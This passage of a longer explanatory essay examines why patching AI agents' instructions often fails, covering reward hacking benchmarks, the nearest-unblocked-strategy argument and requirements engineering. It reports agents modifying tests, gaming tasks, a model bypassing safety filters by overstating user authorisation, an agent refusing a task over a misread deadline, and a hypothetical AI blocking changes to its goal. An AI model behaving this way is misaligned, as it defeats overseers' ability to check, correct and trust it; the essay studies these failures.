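Khatri suggests that earlier studies disagree because they used different agents, and a task that is borderline for one agent can be hopeless or trivial for another. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gloaguen and colleagues tested Codex as well as Claude Code. The effect on effort may also depend on what the file contains. One file in Khatri's experiment included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With that file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7 and finished about 24% sooner, though this comparison covers only five tasks.

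These success rates are weak evidence about the effects of added clauses. The researchers counted a task as solved if the new code passed a set of tests, and many clauses concern things the tests don't measure. An agent could fix a bug, pass every test and still delete a file that its owner wanted to keep.

### Six weeks of repairs in one repository

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) contains the most detailed record of patches and their results. Its author, an independent researcher, built and maintained his own system of text files and small programs for his job search, language learning and personal deadlines. Three AI agent tools edited it daily under shared rules. Over six weeks, he logged 118 repeatable failures and the fix for each.

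For 39 of these 118 failures, a failure of the same kind is known to have happened again after the fix. Eight did not recur for at least a week. The outcome of the other 71 is unknown, mostly because the fix came less than a week before the study ended. Only 23 of the fixes added or changed a written rule, so the 39 recurrences cannot all be failures of added clauses. Another 38 fixes used program code or settings. In the other 57 cases, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi only corrected the affected document, which did nothing to prevent a repeat.

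The largest group, with 48 failures, was stale documentation, meaning statements that had been true until something else in the collection changed. He wrote automatic checks for it, but within one to nine days of each new check, documentation went stale in a different way. On 24 September he added a check for files that must change together. Agents then left wrong counts of scripts and skills (instruction files for particular tasks) in the documentation, and he added checks for those on 3 October. References to scripts that no longer existed appeared next and were fixed on 9 October. On 14 October he had a language model audit the whole collection, and it found 38 more stale statements.

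Each check stopped the pattern it described, but the collection kept changing in ways that no check covered. The total of 48 failures depends heavily on how hard he looked, since 35 of them come from that one day of audits. He later tested the audit on 47 stale statements he already knew about. A single run with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the best of three models, found about half.

Some fixes caused new problems. A guard against destructive commands blocked a harmless edit that only quoted such a command, and did so again weeks later. A timer that kept files synchronised also changed them while agents were working, causing conflicts. In another case, an agent removed a personal identifier from a file and then wrote it into the log entry about the removal.

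To test whether the fixes still mattered, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated five old failures in copies of the collection, each with and without its fix. He ran each version three times with Sonnet 5.5.

| Original failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left old skill counts in the documentation | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoted a decision that had been reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
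| Used a forbidden dash in a letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Destroyed unsaved notes | Guard on commands | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimated how long a job would take | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

Only the skill-count failure recurred, and the check stopped it. The newer model no longer seems to make the other mistakes, but the evidence is thin. The written ban on dashes was in force in both versions, so that test measured only the effect of the additional check. The agent never attempted the destructive command, so the guard had nothing to block. Only the test of the reversed decision removed a written rule, and three runs could easily miss an occasional mistake. The original failures also happened on other models, and the recreated tasks may have lacked whatever triggered them.

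The fifth test failed because of another clause, a rule to put off inessential work when a deadline was near. The computer's clock showed a later date than the copied files did, so old deadlines looked urgent and the agent refused the task in all six runs. An older model, Sonnet 4.5, attempted the task and overestimated the time in two of three runs with the rule against overestimating and in two of three without it.

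All of this evidence comes from one person's files, with three runs per condition. The same person wrote most of the fixes and chose which failures to replay. Still, evidence of what happens to fixes after someone writes them is rare.

### Clauses, checks and procedures

In the replays, an automatic check prevented a failure while a written rule made no measurable difference. In *ContextCov*, a larger study cited by Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, turning written instructions into checks that a program enforces also raised compliance, from 67.0% to 88.3%. A check works even when the agent has overlooked the clause, because it can reject the result and report the error to the agent. But someone must be able to express the requirement in code. The inbox owner could easily block the delete function, but following "leave any message that is waiting for my answer" still requires judgement.

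In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, and changed both Claude's instructions and its tools. In the first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude gave discounts too freely. After an employee questioned this, Claude announced that it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days.

For the second phase, described in December 2025, Anthropic revised the instructions and added tools, including customer records and a display of what the shop had paid for each item. It singled out as especially useful a procedure that required the agent to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. This procedure was still a clause in the agent's instructions, but it prescribed steps instead of a result. The shop did better in this phase, but Anthropic had also switched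 to newer models, so the improvement can't be credited to the clauses, the procedures or the tools alone.

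## Agents that find the nearest behaviour still allowed

An agent can obey a new clause and still do almost the same thing as before. The inbox owner banned the archiving of unopened mail, but the agent can snooze the flight notice instead, and the owner still misses it. Snoozing is the nearest unblocked strategy, the permitted behaviour most like the forbidden one. The term comes from *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI safety. The article argues that people should expect this problem to keep coming back when they repair a goal by forbidding one bad behaviour after another.

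The argument runs as follows:

1. The agent ranks the behaviours open to it by a criterion that differs from what its designer wants.
2. A behaviour that the designer dislikes ranks highest.
3. Similar behaviours get the same result in slightly different ways, so they rank nearly as high.
4. The designer forbids the top behaviour, but the ban covers only the cases the designer pictured, and some of the similar behaviours fall outside it.
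5. The agent moves to the highest-ranked behaviour that remains, which is probably one of those.

The ban removes one option, but whatever made that option score well is still in the goal. The agent therefore doesn't have to be hostile to move to the nearest behaviour still allowed.

### An AI told to make people happy

Arbital's main example is an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness, defined by the state of people's brains. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers are encouraged and make it more capable, so it starts to consider options it could not think of before.

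| What the AI plans | What the programmers add |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | A penalty of 100 points for giving people heroin |
| Give people cocaine | Penalties for the other prohibited drugs |
| Invent a happiness drug that isn't on the list | A ban on forcing any mind-altering drug on people |
| Build a separate machine to give out heroin | An extension of the ban to machines in general |
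| Pay humans to give out heroin | An extension to anyone who drugs people against their will |
| Advertise heroin so that people choose to take it | A penalty of 100 points for persuading people to use drugs |
| Alter people's brains to produce huge amounts of their own opiates | Nothing, because the AI can now prevent changes to its goal |

Let Uᵢ(x) be the AI's score for behaviour x before a patch, and let Pᵢ be the set of behaviours that the patch describes. With a penalty of 100, the new score is

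Uᵢ₊₁(x) = Uᵢ(x) − 100 if x is in Pᵢ, and Uᵢ(x) otherwise.

A behaviour just outside Pᵢ therefore keeps its whole score, however closely it resembles the ones inside.

The AI behaves well for a while between failures. After the penalty for persuasion, it goes back to helping with the garbage, and it fails again only once it has become more capable and has more options. Good behaviour after a patch may therefore mean only that the agent has not yet found the next behaviour. The programmers also have to correct the patches themselves, for example by adjusting the ban on involuntary drugging so that the AI doesn't try to close the better parts of psychiatric hospitals.

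The story makes the programmers' job easier in some ways, since they see each plan before the AI carries it out. According to Arbital, it might end harmlessly if the AI kept checking new kinds of plan with people and never deceived them or resisted changes to its goal. The article advises against relying on that, and recommends listing what an agent may do instead of what it may not.

### Five behaviours and two patches

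The same thing can happen with an inbox. Suppose an agent is deciding what to do with an unopened flight notice, and it scores each option mostly by whether that option empties the inbox. The numbers are invented, and both scales run from 0 to 10.

| What the agent does with the notice | Agent's score | Owner's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Archives it | 9.9 | 2 |
| Snoozes it until the next evening | 9.8 | 1 |
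| Marks it as spam | 9.7 | 0 |
| Moves it to a folder called "Later" | 9.6 | 3 |
| Leaves it in the inbox and alerts the owner | 2.0 | 10 |

The agent archives the notice. When the owner bans archiving unopened mail, the agent snoozes the notice instead. When the owner bans snoozing, the agent marks it as spam. The two bans have lowered the agent's score by only 0.2 points, but the owner's rating has dropped from 2 to 0. The owner would need two more bans to get the behaviour they want.

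A single clause, "leave unopened mail in the inbox", would rule out all four bad options. The owner could also change the scoring so that taking the notice out of the inbox earned 8 points less. The top four scores would then fall to between 1.6 and 1.9, and leaving the notice there would win without any ban. Both repairs depend on the owner seeing what the bad options have in common. Real agents also have more than five options, so one might get around the clause by opening the notice itself and then archiving it as opened mail.

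### What "patch-resistant" means

People who accept this argument sometimes call the problem patch-resistant, meaning that most simple fixes will fail and the same difficulty will come up again somewhere else. A patch-resistant problem can still have a solution, because the label depends on what people currently know how to do. For example, someone might believe that an agent whose goal covered everything people value would rarely have this problem, and that such an agent is possible, but that nobody yet knows how to build one. That person would call the problem patch-resistant today but might drop the label once people learn how.

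Patches can solve some problems of this kind. In noughts and crosses, a designer who wants to keep an agent out of the centre can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square plays the same role. Chess has far too many positions to check, but its rules define winning exactly, so programmers don't have to keep patching the goal. According to Arbital, trouble is likely when there are too many options to list and nobody can state exactly which outcomes are good. People also exploit gaps in rules, as when taxpayers and drug makers adapt to a new law.

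An early example comes from the 1980s, when Douglas Lenat used his program Eurisko to design fleets for a naval war game. The rules let damaged ships trade places with the ships that carried fuel behind the lines, so Eurisko suggested using warships as fuel carriers, ready to replace damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules to slow down the swap, but Lenat reported that the changes created more loopholes than they removed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it would not slow the rest of the fleet, which got it out of the way just as the swap had.

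The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Arbital's article, agreed that a system built to maximise something by any method not on a banned list looked doomed, and thought this was a reason to expect that sensible people would not build one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, replied that they might disagree about whether advanced agents would maximise anything over a wide range of options. Yudkowsky expected that they would, including agents designed to do whatever people approve of.

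Language models complicate this dispute. The inbox owner writes a goal with a list of banned methods, the kind of specification Christiano thought sensible people would avoid. But an agent built on a language model doesn't necessarily maximise what the words literally demand, so the argument applies only as far as the agent behaves as if it did.

### How much harm an omission can do

The argument so far implies that the next behaviour will resemble the last one, but not how bad it will be. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about how much a person can lose when a goal omits some of the things they value.

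In their model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and the person's utility U(s) rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once the limit is reached, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute i also has a lowest possible value, bᵢ. The person gives the agent a goal that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L), and the agent pursues that goal as far as it can.

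One of their examples is a system that recommends content on a website. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only the first two, because they are easier to measure. The values below are illustrative, and no attribute can fall below zero.

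| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Later still | 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 19.5 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The system's score, ad revenue plus engagement, rises throughout. The designers' utility rises at first, then falls below its starting point. If the designers checked only at the second stage, they would conclude that the goal was working.

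The theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be as large as one likes. One condition is that the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact for every utility level u. Roughly, this means that if anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than u. Diminishing returns can produce this situation, because each extra unit of an attribute then adds less and less utility for the resources it uses.

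The other condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. For any utility level u, the agent ends up at u or worse if that attribute's minimum is low enough. Under these conditions, the result holds for every continuous goal that omits an attribute and rewards increases in the ones it mentions, whatever method the agent uses to pursue it.

An incomplete goal isn't necessarily ruinous when the conditions fail. If the set isn't compact for some u, the agent can pursue at least one incomplete goal to its limit while utility keeps returning to u or better. A high floor also limits the loss, as in the table, where a floor of zero keeps it to about 1.9 points. Locking an e-mail agent's delete function similarly limits the possible harm, even if the goal still leaves something out.

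### Changing the goal along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person revise the goal at regular intervals or switch the agent off. Without further assumptions, this doesn't guarantee any benefit. Before the next revision, the agent might sacrifice a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in one the goal includes, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

The picture improves if the agent is efficient, meaning that it takes from omitted attributes only what it needs to raise the ones in its goal. The person should then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is

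(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

An attribute's sensitivity is the extra utility gained for each unit of resources spent on it. In the website example it equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for ad revenue and engagement, and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers chose the right two. At the second stage all four sensitivities are 0.1, and the designers should stop the system. If they wait until the third stage, diversity and well-being have the higher sensitivity (0.13 against 0.08), so the designers should switch the goal to those two.

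Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when an efficient agent improves its score on such a goal, it also raises the person's utility, as long as the world stays close to its current state. If the person checks often and changes the goal in time, these improvements can add up. This requires that the agent change the world slowly enough for the person to react and not interfere with the revisions. The proof also assumes that utility and the resource limit are smooth and have suitable curvature.

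The researchers get a stronger result for an agent that can also hold every omitted attribute constant. If each new goal pairs the most sensitive attributes with the least sensitive ones, the process converges to the best possible state. But they say it is hard to keep an agent from affecting a large and unknown set of things.

Unlike the patches in the happiness story, these revisions replace attributes instead of adding bans, so the goal never has to include more than J attributes. The designers also see the whole state of the world and know what every attribute is worth to them, including those the goal omits. By contrast, the owner of an inbox may not see the archived flight notice. The theorem is therefore a good argument for revising a goal early and often, but it assumes the designers can already see what is missing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the theorem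 among works on another remedy, limiting how hard an agent optimises. In the website example, that would mean stopping the system around the second stage.

### Learning what the patches have in common

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, proposed that an agent could learn from the patches people make to its goal. He imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and when the owner bans that too, it breaks a red one. Instead of waiting for a ban on every colour, the robot could ask what the bans have in common and conclude that it shouldn't break vases. Armstrong hoped that agents might eventually infer rules far removed from the patches they had seen, such as a ban on imprisoning small children. Inverse reward design similarly treats the rewards a designer specifies as evidence of what the designer wants.

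One objection is that the examples may not be enough. Arbital points out that people use the single word "poisonous" for a very complicated set of molecules. What people consider a bad outcome may be just as complicated, so an agent could learn a rule that fits every patch so far and still get the next case wrong.

The simplest rule that fits the patches may be wrong. Vases are an easy case because "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But if a person rewards an agent for good work by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be a simpler explanation of the rewards than "do good work". An agent that adopts that explanation has a reason to manipulate the person. Armstrong asked whether a system could learn from patches without learning to manipulate people.

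Another criticism is that nobody would write such narrow patches. A child scolded for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break blue ones, and a competent programmer could forbid breaking the merchandise in general. This criticism makes the vase example less realistic, but it doesn't apply when the programmer can't see what the failures have in common.

Language models have probably made Armstrong's idea easier to carry out. They learn from human writing, so they already have the concept of a vase and a good idea of why people don't want theirs broken. But an agent that understands the purpose of a rule can still act against that purpose, and experiments with coding agents show how often this happens.

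### Coding agents told not to game their tests

A coding agent can sometimes pass the tests meant to check its code without doing the job. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this by changing tests to contradict the written task. An agent could pass only by violating the task description, so every pass counted as cheating. The researchers tried several versions of the instructions, all of which told the agent not to modify the tests. The strictest also told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to shape the code to pass it.

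Anthropic has run similar tests on its own models, with and without an instruction not to cheat. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the results for that model and the older Claude Opus 4.6.

| Source | Model and task | Cheating with a looser instruction or none | Cheating with a stricter instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
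| Zhong and colleagues | o3, short problems | over 85% | 33% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, realistic projects | 66% | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1, realistic projects | 55% | 50% |
| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 24.0% | 31.6% |
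| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Mythos Preview, computer use | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The instruction nearly eliminated cheating in one case and reduced it in most others, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often on computer tasks when given the instruction. The same wording can work well on short problems and poorly on realistic ones. All these tasks were impossible to complete honestly, so the cheating rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary work.

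METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that o3 gamed one of its research engineering tasks almost every time, and that changing the prompt helped little. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a software engineer's small replication. The model gamed the task in all ten runs, and kept doing so after the engineer added a sentence ruling out the shortcut and then rewrote the whole prompt more clearly. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification cut the number to three runs in ten. The rewritten prompt had already stated the rule plainly, so a lack of clarity can't explain the earlier failures. Another language model judged the runs, and ten runs per prompt allow only a rough estimate.

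Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested a wider range of work, including sales, customer service and sorting e-mail. They told each model not to use the loophole they had built into the task. Gaming became less common in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had seldom done it anyway. It fell almost to zero in the sales task but much less in the coding tasks. The researchers expect such instructions to work less well in practice because designers won't know every loophole in advance.

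### Giving the agent another way out

A ban on cheating leaves the agent with tests it can't pass honestly. Zhong and colleagues therefore let agents stop and flag the task for a human. On the realistic projects, where agents already had the strict instruction, this option cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had similarly mixed results when they told models they could skip an impossible task. In a data-entry exercise with one missing assignment, gaming fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for the other models. Across the three impossible tasks, the option to skip greatly reduced gaming by models from OpenAI and xAI, but had no effect on gaming by the other models or slightly increased it.

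When permission to stop works, it changes how the agent ranks its options, much as giving the agent an order of priority for the inbox does. If "leave the message and tell me" counts as success, the agent has less reason to look for another way to hide the message.

### Whether real agents fit the argument

The nearest unblocked strategy argument predicts that an agent will obey a patch and find a similar behaviour that is still allowed. Most of these experiments don't test this directly, because an agent that takes a forbidden shortcut has disobeyed the patch. Zhong and colleagues saw both behaviours on the realistic projects. The Claude models usually cheated by modifying the tests, which broke an explicit rule. GPT-5 and o3 did this too, but they often left the tests alone and cheated in other ways. When the researchers made it impossible to change the tests, cheating fell most for models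 like Opus 4.1, but other kinds of cheating continued. This fits the argument, but every version of the prompt banned changes to the tests, so the study can't show whether the ban pushed agents towards the alternatives.

The argument also depends on the agent searching widely for ways to score well. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning. The trained models gamed their tasks more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Letting a model reason for longer also increased gaming, but the effect was weaker. Part of the difference between the paired models may be due to ability, since some models without the training struggled to get far enough in the harder tasks to game them.

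Language models can also find loopholes in real rules. In *Import AI 460*, Clark (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed past amendments from regulations and trained models on the older versions. The models rediscovered 61.25% of the strategies that the amendments had blocked, although nobody directly told them to exploit loopholes.

The premise that the agent ignores intent is weaker. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic on a test in which the model found a way around a written policy. The model stopped doing this when the instructions explained the policy's purpose instead of just forbidding one route. The explanation would not have changed the behaviour of an agent that only maximised a score within the literal rules. The inbox owner could try adding "because I need to see anything that might change my plans" to the clause about unopened mail.

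Prohibitions can have different effects during training. Anthropic researchers studied models that learned to game their training tasks and found that strict instructions against gaming made the models more likely to sabotage and lie, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The result is a warning to developers who train models, but it doesn't show that an owner's ban makes a finished agent more dishonest.

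Newer models seem to respect explicit limits better, though not perfectly. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints. In its monitoring, Anthropic still found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. It did this to finish the user's task, which is the motive the argument assumes. These cases and a few related ones made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Most outputs probably never involved a blocked route, so the rate among those that did could be much higher.

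## How requirements engineers look for exceptions in advance

The inbox owner finds out what the goal is missing by letting the agent make mistakes. People who design software for ambulances or spacecraft can't rely on that, so they look for exceptions before anyone builds the system. This is part of requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system should achieve in the real world and what its software must do to achieve it.

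Requirements engineers expect the first statement of a goal to be too ideal. According to van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000), in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, such statements assume that people, devices and programs will all behave as expected, and sooner or later some of them won't. For example, a journal's editors may want every review back within four weeks, but a reviewer may have the wrong deadline in mind, never receive the request or be unable to open the paper. Conditions like these, under which a goal fails, are called obstacles. In obstacle analysis, engineers derive obstacles from the goal itself, then change the goal or the system to deal with them.

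### Working backwards from failure

Let G be the goal and Dom the known facts about the domain, which is the part of the world the system works in. A condition O is an obstacle to G if

1. {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G, meaning that O and the facts together imply that the goal fails, and
2. {O, Dom} ⊭ false, meaning that O doesn't contradict the facts, so it can happen.

The second condition rules out violations of the goal that can't happen. Suppose a device must raise an alarm if the pressure drops while it is running, and someone worries that the alarm stays silent during start-up. The silence is not an obstacle, because the device can't be starting up and running at the same time.

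Many goals have the form "whenever C happens, T will eventually happen". For these, van Lamsweerde and Letier give a simple procedure:

1. Negate the goal: C happens, but T never does.
2. List the conditions that T depends on.
3. Suppose that one of those conditions fails. Each failure is a candidate obstacle.
4. Repeat this for each obstacle until the causes are specific enough to deal with.

One of their examples is a program that schedules meetings. Its goal is for people to attend a meeting if they are invited, know about it and find the time convenient. A person can attend only if the meeting takes place, the date still suits them on the day, and they have the right date in mind. The obstacles are therefore an indefinite postponement, a last-minute difficulty and a mistake about the date. An engineer who doesn't know what attendance depends on can ask the people who attend.

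Engineers can also use an informal version, which relies on a checklist. For any information an agent needs, the engineer asks whether it could be missing, late, wrong, out of date, forgotten or confused with something else. This is easier, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting list of exceptions is correct or complete.

### When a list of obstacles is complete

A set of obstacles O₁, …, Oₙ is complete if

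{¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom} ⊨ G.

In words, if none of the obstacles occurs, the facts guarantee that the goal succeeds.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier illustrate this with an example based on a real aircraft incident. A plane moving along the runway must be able to use reverse thrust to slow down. Its software enables reverse thrust when the wheels are turning, so the designers have assumed that the wheels turn whenever the plane moves along the runway. That assumption fails if the wheels aren't out, if something blocks them, or if the plane is aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water). This list of obstacles is complete only if the engineers know that nothing else can stop the wheels from turning.

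Completeness therefore depends on what people know about the domain. Engineers who had never heard of aquaplaning might believe that wheels always turn when they are out and unblocked. They could then validly prove that a list of two obstacles was complete, but the proof would rest on a false belief.

To check a list for gaps, the engineer asks whether the goal could fail even if none of the listed obstacles occurred. This search should be exhaustive for safety and security goals, but for less important goals it can stop once the remaining risk is acceptable.

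### Obstacles to an empty inbox

The inbox instruction originally specified only an empty inbox by six. This goal fails if anything is still in the inbox at six, so the obstacles include a mail server that is down, a message that arrives at 5:59 and a clock set to the wrong time zone. None of these leads to any of the four clauses the owner later added. Obstacle analysis identifies ways a goal can fail, so it does not cover an agent that achieves the stated goal by deleting every message.

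The owner can get further by first asking why they want an empty inbox. Van Lamsweerde and Letier use "why" questions to find the broader goals behind a stated one. If the owner answers, "I want to read everything that matters, and I want every question to get an answer," working backwards from this goal gives a much more useful list.

| What the goal depends on | How it can fail | Later clause that this anticipates |
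|---|---|---|
| The message still exists. | The agent deletes it. | Do not delete anything. |
| A question stays in view as a reminder. | It leaves the inbox before anyone has answered it. | Leave any message that is waiting for my answer. |
| An unread message is where the owner looks. | It leaves the inbox before the owner has read it. | Do not archive anything I have not opened. |
| The owner looks in time. | The owner doesn't open the inbox until the plane has left. | None |

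This produces three of the four clauses at the start. It also describes the trouble more generally than the owner's patches did, because "It leaves the inbox before the owner has read it" covers archiving, snoozing and every other way of moving a message out of sight. None of the five versions addressed the problem in the last row, that keeping a flight notice in the inbox doesn't help someone who is asleep.

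The analysis misses "do not send anything in my name", because an agent that replies to the landlord has answered the question. To find that clause, the owner would have to state another goal, such as being the only person who writes in their name. The table is also much easier to produce when the failures are already known. An owner who had never missed a flight notice might not have thought about where they look for mail.

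### Ways to deal with an obstacle

A patch is only one possible response to an obstacle. Van Lamsweerde and Letier describe several, and the table shows how they apply to messages that leave the inbox before the owner has read them.

| Response | What the owner could do |
|---|---|
| Replace the goal | Ask the agent only to archive newsletters and receipts that the owner has read. |
| Weaken the goal | Ask for an inbox that is empty except for unread messages. |
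| Prevent the obstacle | Forbid the agent to move unread messages. |
| Give the task to another agent | Have a human assistant sort the mail. |
| Change the surroundings | Ask the airline to send flight changes by text message. |
| Restore the goal afterwards | Tell the agent to put back any unread message it has moved. |
| Limit the damage | Have the agent list the unread messages it moved each evening. |
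| Do nothing | Accept the risk for advertisements. |

Another response is to make the obstacle rarer by influencing people, as libraries do when they charge fines for late books.

In these terms, an exception weakens the goal, while a ban prevents an obstacle. A ban adds a goal without changing the old one. Van Lamsweerde and Letier warn that a new goal can interfere with existing ones, so engineers need to check for conflicts again. The owner skipped this check when they banned the archiving of unopened mail.

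Weakening a goal can also mean adding a new requirement. In the meeting example, some people hear about the meeting too late to attend. The engineer can limit the goal to people who heard at least a set number of days ahead, but must then require the program to tell everyone by that deadline. Otherwise the program could satisfy the weaker goal by telling everyone too late.

### A test on the London ambulance failures

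Van Lamsweerde and Letier tried their method on London's computer system for dispatching ambulances, which failed twice, in October and November 1992. They reconstructed the system's goals, largely from the official inquiry report, and looked for obstacles to each. Their list covered the problems that occurred during the two failures and many others that could have occurred.

One obstacle was that a crew might take a printed order meant for another ambulance. Many of the reported failures came from handling this badly. A possible remedy was to leave the location off the printed order and show it only on a terminal inside the right ambulance. But the terminals could break down, which is another obstacle, and the remedy would be risky if that was likely.

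The test shows that the method can express what went wrong in a complicated real system. It is weaker evidence that experts would have found the same obstacles before 1992, because van Lamsweerde and Letier worked from a report that described the failures.

### What engineers discovered after launch

Spacecraft are a better test of how much careful people miss, because engineers test the software extensively before launch and record what goes wrong afterwards. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* (2003), Lutz and Mikulski examined 189 critical reports from seven spacecraft launched between 1989 and 1999. Operators filed a report whenever a spacecraft behaved unexpectedly, so the reports include near misses as well as failures.

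Of the 189 reports, 44 led to changes in the onboard software, and 11 of those changes introduced a new requirement. In those 11 cases, the engineers had left something out or circumstances had changed. None of the 11 corrected an old requirement that was wrong.

Seven of the new requirements dealt with rare events. In one case, debris drifted into view and temporarily stopped a spacecraft from working out its position. In another, both a unit and its backup failed, and the resulting messages overflowed the queue. In a third, the software requested data just as the data became unavailable.

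The other four compensated for hardware that had failed or had unexpected limits. Some of these are hard to classify as either omissions or changes in the world. A damaged solar panel is clearly a change, but in another case, electrical noise in sensors near an antenna was probably there from the start.

In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (2004), Lutz and Mikulski added reports from testing two Mars rovers. They also counted cases where engineers met a new requirement by changing the operators' procedures instead of the software.

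| | Testing of two rovers | Operation of seven spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Reports examined | 463, of any severity | 189, all critical |
| Reports that concerned the software on board | 218 | 44 |
| New requirements met by changing that software | 46 | 11 |
| New requirements met by changing procedures | 3 | 7 |

New requirements accounted for 21% of the software reports in testing and 25% in operation. The reports differ in severity and come from different spacecraft, so these figures don't mean that testing failed to reduce the problem. The missing requirements found in testing mostly concerned subtle interactions between components, while those found after launch usually resulted from rare situations and ageing hardware.

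Rare situations also arose outside the most dangerous parts of a mission. *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations* (2004) later analyzed 199 critical reports from the same seven spacecraft. Only 36 of the problems (18%) arose during critical phases such as launch, landing or entry into orbit. About a third arose during recovery from an earlier fault, during a special procedure or after a hardware failure. An engineer who tested only the critical phases would have missed most of the problems.

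Lutz and Mikulski found it hard to see how better work on requirements could have prevented the 11 changes. They still recommend thorough analysis of possible failures, partly because notes on an unaddressed problem can help engineers respond if it occurs. This is a modest claim for looking ahead, and it comes from engineers with far more expertise and money than the owner of an inbox.

Their advice on surprises is easier to copy. During testing, one engineer expected a switched-off unit to reject commands, but the commands stayed pending and took effect when it restarted. The software was working as specified, but Lutz and Mikulski point out that behaviour that surprises a tester may later surprise an operator, with worse results. Of the 64 test reports that led to no change, 26 described misunderstandings that could happen again in operation. An inbox owner who sees the agent do something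 harmless but unexpected might ask what the same behaviour would do to a more important message.

They also recommend putting new requirements into software rather than procedures when an error would be serious. A procedure works only if people follow it every time, and in several of the reports people hadn't. Written clauses for an agent have a similar weakness, since the agent may not always follow them, and automatic checks can avoid it.

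### Gaps in the goal and changes in the world

Even a perfect search at the start can't anticipate everything an owner will want a year later. Judging how much such a search could achieve requires separating requirements that people overlooked from those that became necessary later. *Causes of requirement change*, a systematic review, found only five papers with empirical findings on the question.

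In *Analysis of Requirements Volatility during Software Development Life Cycle*, Nurmuliani, Zowghi and Fowell (2004) followed about 120 professional developers through one release of a large software product. Over 16 months, the developers submitted 78 formal change requests, 42 of them about requirements. The researchers classified the 37 requests that asked for only one kind of change.

| Kind of change | Number | Reasons |
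|---|---|---|
| Addition | 21 | Better design 8, extended functions 6, product strategy 3, missing requirement 2, defect in an earlier release 2 |
| Deletion | 8 | Obsolete 3, redundant 2, wrong 1, better design 1, less work 1 |
| Modification | 8 | Clearer wording 3, better design 3, product strategy 1, conflict between functions 1 |

Between two and ten of the 21 additions filled gaps in the requirements, depending on what counts as a gap. Two were labeled "missing requirement". Another eight were labeled "better design", which included changes that developers requested because they had come to understand the product better. Counting such changes as gaps assumes that someone can overlook a requirement before they know enough to think of it. The same question arises with the developers who graded a language model's output and changed their standards as they went.

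Requirements changed most often when people reviewed the documents. In May 2002, at the end of requirements analysis, the number of changes equalled 16.85% of all requirements. By November it was zero. Reviews seem to have exposed many problems early, although a lack of changes late in a project can also mean that people have stopped asking for them.

A government software project that ran from April 2009 to August 2010 had much more trouble. The supplier recorded 282 changes, which took up more than half of the project's 4,222 days of work. Only 40 of the 240 requirements never changed. Errors in the specification and a better understanding of the problem accounted for 46% of the cost of the changes. The customer and supplier discovered 55% of these changes only in acceptance testing, when they tried out the software before delivery.

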